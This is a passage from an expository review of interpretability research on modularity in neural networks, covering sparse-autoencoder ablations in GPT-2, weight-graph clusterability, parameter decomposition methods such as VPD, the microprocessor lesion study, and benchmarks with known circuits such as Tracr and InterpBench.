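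Munigety tried it on GPT-2 small and the two-names task, using a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features. Ten of the features responded strongly when a particular name was the right answer and weakly when it was the repeated name. The ratio between the two responses, which measures selectivity, ranged from 5 to 322. Ablating a feature lowered the model's preference for the corresponding name by 0.30 to 1.16 logits. The two most selective features, for "Sid" and "Eve", had the smallest effects, while the three with the largest effects had ratios between 9 and 19.

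The correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With only ten features, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, and the observed correlation shrinks to about −0.24 without "Sid" and "Eve". This is too little evidence to conclude that selective features generally matter less, but ranking these ten by selectivity would have put two of the least influential first.

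Munigety also ablated the fifteen most selective features together, and the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. Munigety attributes this to redundant pathways, but the evidence for that is weak. The ten most selective features each belong to a different name, so a typical prompt probably involves only one or two of the fifteen, and removing one feature has too small an effect to overturn an average preference of 3.7 logits. Ablating many features for the same name would be a better test.

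When Munigety reworded the prompt to the form "it was John who handed a drink to", the most important attention head had almost the same effect as before (0.96, compared with 1.02). The ten features also remained active at similar levels, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. On names missing from the autoencoder's training data, other features dominated. A group of features can therefore respond consistently across inputs while its influence on the answer changes, so researchers must repeat the interventions as well as the recordings to show that a grouping holds across inputs.

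## Checks from the weights and from networks of known design

Swapping activations, drawing attribution graphs and searching for subspaces all start from a network's activity on chosen inputs. Researchers can check the results against the weights, which stay the same for every input, or try the same methods on systems they understand. If a method reports modules where the designer put none, or misses modules the designer built, its results on an unfamiliar network are less credible.

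### Clusters in the weight graph

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for structural modularity using the weights alone. They treated neurons as points in a graph and joined neurons in adjacent layers by edges, each as strong as the absolute value of the weight. An algorithm called spectral clustering then divided the neurons into 12 groups with a low normalised cut:

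$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the edges that leave group $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of its members' total edge strengths. Each term is the share of a group's edge strength that leads outside it. In the four-unit example used for Q (0.9 within the pairs AB and CD, 0.1 across them), AB and CD each have a volume of 2.2, of which 0.4 leads outside, so the n-cut is $0.4/2.2 + 0.4/2.2 \approx 0.36$. Grouping A with C and B with D gives about 1.82.

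A few very large weights can produce a low n-cut wherever they lie. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. In networks with four hidden layers, trained to classify digits or clothing, training usually lowered the n-cut from a starting value between 10.2 and 10.4. Dropout also made networks more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Each of the six larger image classifiers they downloaded, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet, was more clusterable than 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. A mid-sized network trained on a smaller dataset usually showed no such advantage unless it was trained with both dropout and pruning, which removes weak connections.

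Filan and colleagues also tested whether the task affects clusterability. They trained networks to take two images side by side and give the last digit of the sum of their classes, which a network can compute by processing each half separately. These networks were more clusterable, relative to shuffled copies, than networks trained on pairs of images from the same class, but their n-cuts were no lower.

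Clusters of weights need not have separate functions. Lange and colleagues suggest that dropout can create near-copies of units, and copies with similar connections will cluster even though they do the same thing. The graph can also change without any change in what the network computes. If a neuron's activation function only replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes the strengths of the graph's edges but not the network's output. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper that used the same kind of clustering, called a low n-cut "modularity", but "clusterability" is a safer word.

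Shlomi Hod and others measured the importance and coherence of clusters of neurons in *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Importance is how much the network's performance depends on a cluster, and coherence is how consistently the cluster's neurons respond to the same features of the input. Clusters found from the weights alone were often important and coherent, which links wiring to function. But an important cluster could serve every class the network recognises, so importance is weaker evidence than a double dissociation.

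Róbert Csordás and others started from the function instead, in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020). They froze a trained network and learned a mask for each function that kept or deleted each weight. A penalty on the number of kept weights left only those the function needed. Different functions tended to use different weights, but the networks often failed to reuse weights for the same function. For example, when a network had to add two pairs of numbers that arrived at different inputs, it learned addition twice instead of sharing one adder. A researcher who grouped the features of such a network by their causes would find two groups that perform the same function.

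### Splitting a weight matrix

Masks keep or delete whole weights, so they cannot separate two functions that share a weight. Parameter decomposition can separate them because it expresses the weights as a sum of overlapping parts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) motivates this approach by arguing that if training encodes a network's mechanisms in its weights, it is natural to look for them there.

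Take the two neurons from the earlier example that carry a grammar feature and an arithmetic feature as $a + b$ and $a - b$. The matrix that produces them from $(a, b)$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each product on the right is a rank-one matrix, which reads the input along one direction and writes along another. One part reads only grammar and the other only arithmetic, although both write to both neurons. On a sentence without arithmetic, $b$ is zero, so deleting the arithmetic part has no effect. The same matrix can be split into one part per neuron, but then every sentence with grammar or arithmetic needs both parts. Preferring parts that few inputs need therefore selects the split by function.

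Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned this preference into a training procedure, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It begins with many components, each as large as the entire network, and adjusts them with three losses:

1. The components have to sum to the network's weights.
2. For each input, the algorithm uses gradients to estimate which components matter most. A network made only of the top few has to reproduce the original output.
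3. A penalty discourages components from using more directions or layers than they need.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose expected parts they could work out. In one that stored 40 features in 10 dimensions, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.996) but were about 6% too small. The method also found a component for each of 100 functions in the 50-neuron network whose compressed computation was later disputed. It did the same for functions spread over two layers. However, it needs a lot of memory, and the researcher has to guess in advance how many components an average input uses.

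### Random removal

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the full-sized components with rank-one subcomponents of single matrices. They also replaced the gradient estimates with a small trained network that predicts how important each subcomponent is on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). If $g_c$ is the predicted importance of subcomponent $c$, the method multiplies the subcomponent by

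$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A necessary subcomponent keeps its full strength, while an unimportant one can end up at any strength. The masked network has to give the original output, both when the masks apply everywhere and when they apply to one layer at a time. A further loss makes the subcomponents sum to the original weights, and a fourth penalises high importance.

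The random strengths matter because unimportant parts should be removable in any combination. Suppose a decomposition contains two parts that cancel each other. Removing both changes nothing, so they would pass a test that removes all unimportant parts at once. Removing only one disrupts the output, which shows that neither is unused.

In the small networks that store features in superposition, the subcomponents matched the expected directions almost perfectly, and their sizes were within about 3% of the correct values. The researchers then inserted a layer that passes on two numbers unchanged. A transcoder could split such a layer into more and more features, but stochastic decomposition found exactly two subcomponents, the minimum needed.

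Stochastic decomposition also corrected an earlier result. Attribution-based decomposition had divided the output matrix of the 50-neuron network into about 100 components, roughly one per function. Stochastic decomposition found 50 subcomponents that were active together on every input, so they behave as one part. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a poorly chosen number of active components, which split what was probably one module into many. Their own method also split the matrix into roughly one subcomponent per function when they set the penalty on importance too high. Researchers can recognise this mistake in a toy network because they know how many components to expect, but nobody knows the right number for a language model.

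The expected answer can also be wrong. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons in the simplified equivalent of the 50-neuron network read and write mostly within 50 directions favoured by an accidental mixing of its inputs. Recovering 100 parts from the original network therefore suggests that the method follows the weights closely, but it doesn't suggest that the network computes 100 separate functions in superposition.

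### Adversarial removal in a language model

Random masks can miss rare but damaging combinations. Suppose 100 unimportant parts each shift an output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. If each part is kept at a random strength, the shifts mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.3. Keeping only the 50 that shift the output up gives an error of 5. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore also used an algorithm to search for the most damaging masks, and called the method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

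They also added a penalty on how often a subcomponent is needed, because one subcomponent could otherwise serve unrelated computations that never occur together. A subcomponent of full importance on $f$ tokens in a batch adds a penalty proportional to $f \log_2(1 + f)$. One needed on six tokens adds $6 \log_2 7 \approx 16.8$, while two that are each needed on three tokens add a total of $2 \times 3 \log_2 4 = 12$, so splitting the subcomponent lowers the penalty.

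The target was a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD found about 10,000 subcomponents in use across its 24 attention and MLP matrices. On average, 205 of them were important at any one token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents active. The last column gives the share of the original training compute needed to reach the same loss.

| Active subcomponents | Loss | Share of training compute |
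|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The sparse description thus reproduces a much less trained version of the model. It also fails when the algorithm searches longer for damaging masks. After 20 steps, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, where zero means identical predictions. After 320 steps, it was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, since an adversary can exploit tiny amounts of interference, but they have no firm criterion for how much robustness is enough.

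VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents when given between half and four times the original number of slots, while the transcoders used more features as their dictionaries grew. The subcomponents themselves are less consistent than their number. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that the best matches between runs from different random starting points had average cosine similarities of only 0.48 for the directions written and 0.51 for those read. Some of this difference may be harmless, since different sets of rank-one parts can add up to the same larger part.

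### Where the weights contradict a trace

VPD can show that a trace used the wrong units. One attention head in the model's second layer attends mostly to the previous token, so a researcher tracing heads would probably identify it as the component responsible for this behaviour. VPD instead found one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix that together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention.

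A circuit can reproduce the right answer and still omit most of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model an opening angle bracket followed by "u, v" and looked for the subcomponents behind its prediction of a closing bracket. Fourteen subcomponents were enough to predict it when everything else was switched off, but they failed completely when an adversary chose the strengths of the others. A search that included such an adversary kept 162 subcomponents for the same prediction one step earlier, after "u".

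In a larger circuit for the prediction after "v", removing the second layer's attention outputs did not seem to harm the prediction while everything outside the circuit was off. In the original model, removing the same subcomponents lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 55% to 1.5%. Testing a circuit only with the rest of the network switched off can therefore miss causes, including those that two abilities share.

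The subcomponents are not modules, because a module could combine many of them across several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping subcomponents that are important at the same token, but they did not tune it carefully and seldom used it. It also cannot group subcomponents of one mechanism that act at different tokens. VPD trains the subcomponents under the assumption that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, so sparse use is evidence of modularity only if the sparse description remains accurate.

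### Decomposing one ability at a time

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduced the compute needed by decomposing only the parts of a network that chosen inputs use. They put everything else into a remainder, which stays active on ordinary text. On the chosen inputs, an adversary weakens or removes the remainder. In the same four-layer model, they extracted the parts that process CSS, the language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the compute used for the full decomposition. The resulting 1,638 subcomponents alone predicted CSS fairly well (a divergence of about 0.6 from the original model) and did much worse on every other language tested (a divergence of 2 or more).

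These 1,638 subcomponents look like a CSS module, but many are also used on other text, so the researchers could not delete them all to remove the CSS ability. Instead, they chose subcomponents that are rarely active elsewhere. Ablating three of these one at a time impaired the model's performance on CSS and left the other languages unchanged. One of the three is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. The model seems to have specialised parts within a larger shared system, much as the task comparisons in larger models suggested.

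The clearest separation came from two memorised phrases in a 12-layer model. Programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Some subcomponents mattered for only one of these completions, and others for both. Ablating the subcomponents specific to one completion erased it with almost no effect on other text. In two cases, the researchers also swapped the output directions of a pair of subcomponents. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Training had not optimised for this swap, so its success is strong evidence that these parts carry the two associations. But short memorised phrases are an easy case, and Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that the method may lose one of several redundant mechanisms.

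### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a processor that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, used in early home computers and game consoles, transistor by transistor, and treated three games as its behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled each of a chip's roughly 3,500 transistors in turn and tested whether three video games still ran. Nearly half the lesions had no effect, and a similar number stopped all three games. The remaining few hundred stopped only one or two. By the usual reasoning, a transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong if disabling it stops only that game, and comparing it with one that stops only Space Invaders when disabled gives a double dissociation.

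The conclusion is wrong because the transistors perform general operations, such as adding binary digits, and the games exist only in the program that the processor runs. A transistor might be necessary for only one game because the other two never use an instruction that requires it. The processor does have modules, including an arithmetic unit and registers that store numbers, but grouping lesions by the game they disrupt does not reveal them.

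Researchers who trace language models by task can make the same mistake. Among the 46 tasks Han and colleagues used, neurons that matter only for arithmetic could perform some general operation that the other tasks don't need. Adding tasks makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. However, Jonas and Kording disabled single transistors, whereas researchers can now swap a chosen variable and predict the new output. Exchanging two numbers inside the processor's arithmetic unit would have given much better evidence of the unit's function than destroying it.

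### Transformers with a known circuit

David Lindner and others built a similar testing ground for language-model research in *Tracr* (2023). Their compiler turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can work out the correct circuit from the program. For example, to compute the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", an MLP layer can mark each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks.

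Arthur Conmy and others tested automated circuit discovery on compiled transformers in 2023. Their algorithm tries removing each connection in turn and keeps those that affect the output. It recovered the circuits almost perfectly when it set removed activations to zero, but less well when it replaced them with activations from other inputs. Miller and colleagues found that the correct circuit depends partly on which replacement is used.

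Compiled networks are easier to trace than trained ones because each variable has its own directions, most weights are zero, and no backup component takes over when another fails. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and others, 2024) provides more realistic cases by training transformers to contain a chosen circuit. The researchers assign each step of a program to a component. They then replace that component's activation with its activation from another input, and train the network to give the answer the program would give if only that step's result had changed. They also swap the activations of components outside the circuit and train the network to keep its output the same.

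The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but the circuit is still known. On these networks, removing connections one at a time recovered the circuits better than plain gradient estimates did, and using integrated gradients improved those estimates. The benchmark may favour such methods because its networks were trained to respond correctly to the same kind of swap that the methods use. It also defines the circuit mainly by heads and MLP layers, so it is a weaker test of whether a method finds the right directions inside them.

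### Transformers trained to have few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and others at OpenAI tried to make circuits easier to find by training language models on computer code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, as few as one in a thousand weights were nonzero. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as many units as possible while keeping the model's performance on the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted equally well overall.

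One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. Another circuit estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the text. The researchers correctly predicted from this that a long text would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Such a prediction about new inputs is better evidence for a circuit than a high faithfulness score on inputs already tested.

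Nobody designed these circuits, so they can't be checked against a known design, as circuits in compiled transformers can. The models show that training can produce small, understandable mechanisms when connections are scarce, but whether ordinary training does so remains an open question. Gao and others found that greater sparsity makes a model of a given size less capable, and they had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their attempts to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one are preliminary.

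### From small networks to large ones

A method's failure on a network of known design is more informative than its success. If the method misses a planted cause in a simple transformer, there is little reason to trust it in a model with superposition, redundancy and self-repair. Finding the planted cause does not show that the method can handle those complications.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and asked a language model to find the odd one out among five texts, four of which activated the same subcomponent. It succeeded 20% of the time, which is chance, although subcomponents in the four-layer model had scored about as well as transcoder features on a similar test. The comparison is imperfect because Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves on single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had tuned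 it for an entire small model.

Cao and colleagues' own method raised the score to 62%, and they used it on a matrix in a model with 8 billion parameters. The method ties each part of a matrix to one activation feature found by a sparse autoencoder trained at the same time, and it compares the reconstruction with the matrix's own output instead of the model's final answer. This makes training easier, but the parts may inherit the feature splitting and absorption that affect sparse autoencoders. The method also drops the requirement that unused parts be removable in any combination, because Cao and colleagues found that it had mixed or negative effects. Its results on large models are therefore a different kind of evidence from VPD's results on a small one.

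A harder test would be to plant a known mechanism in a large, otherwise ordinary model. Researchers could use the training method behind InterpBench to give the model two circuits that share a step, then ask people who don't know the design to trace them. If their method showed two separate modules, it would have missed the shared step.
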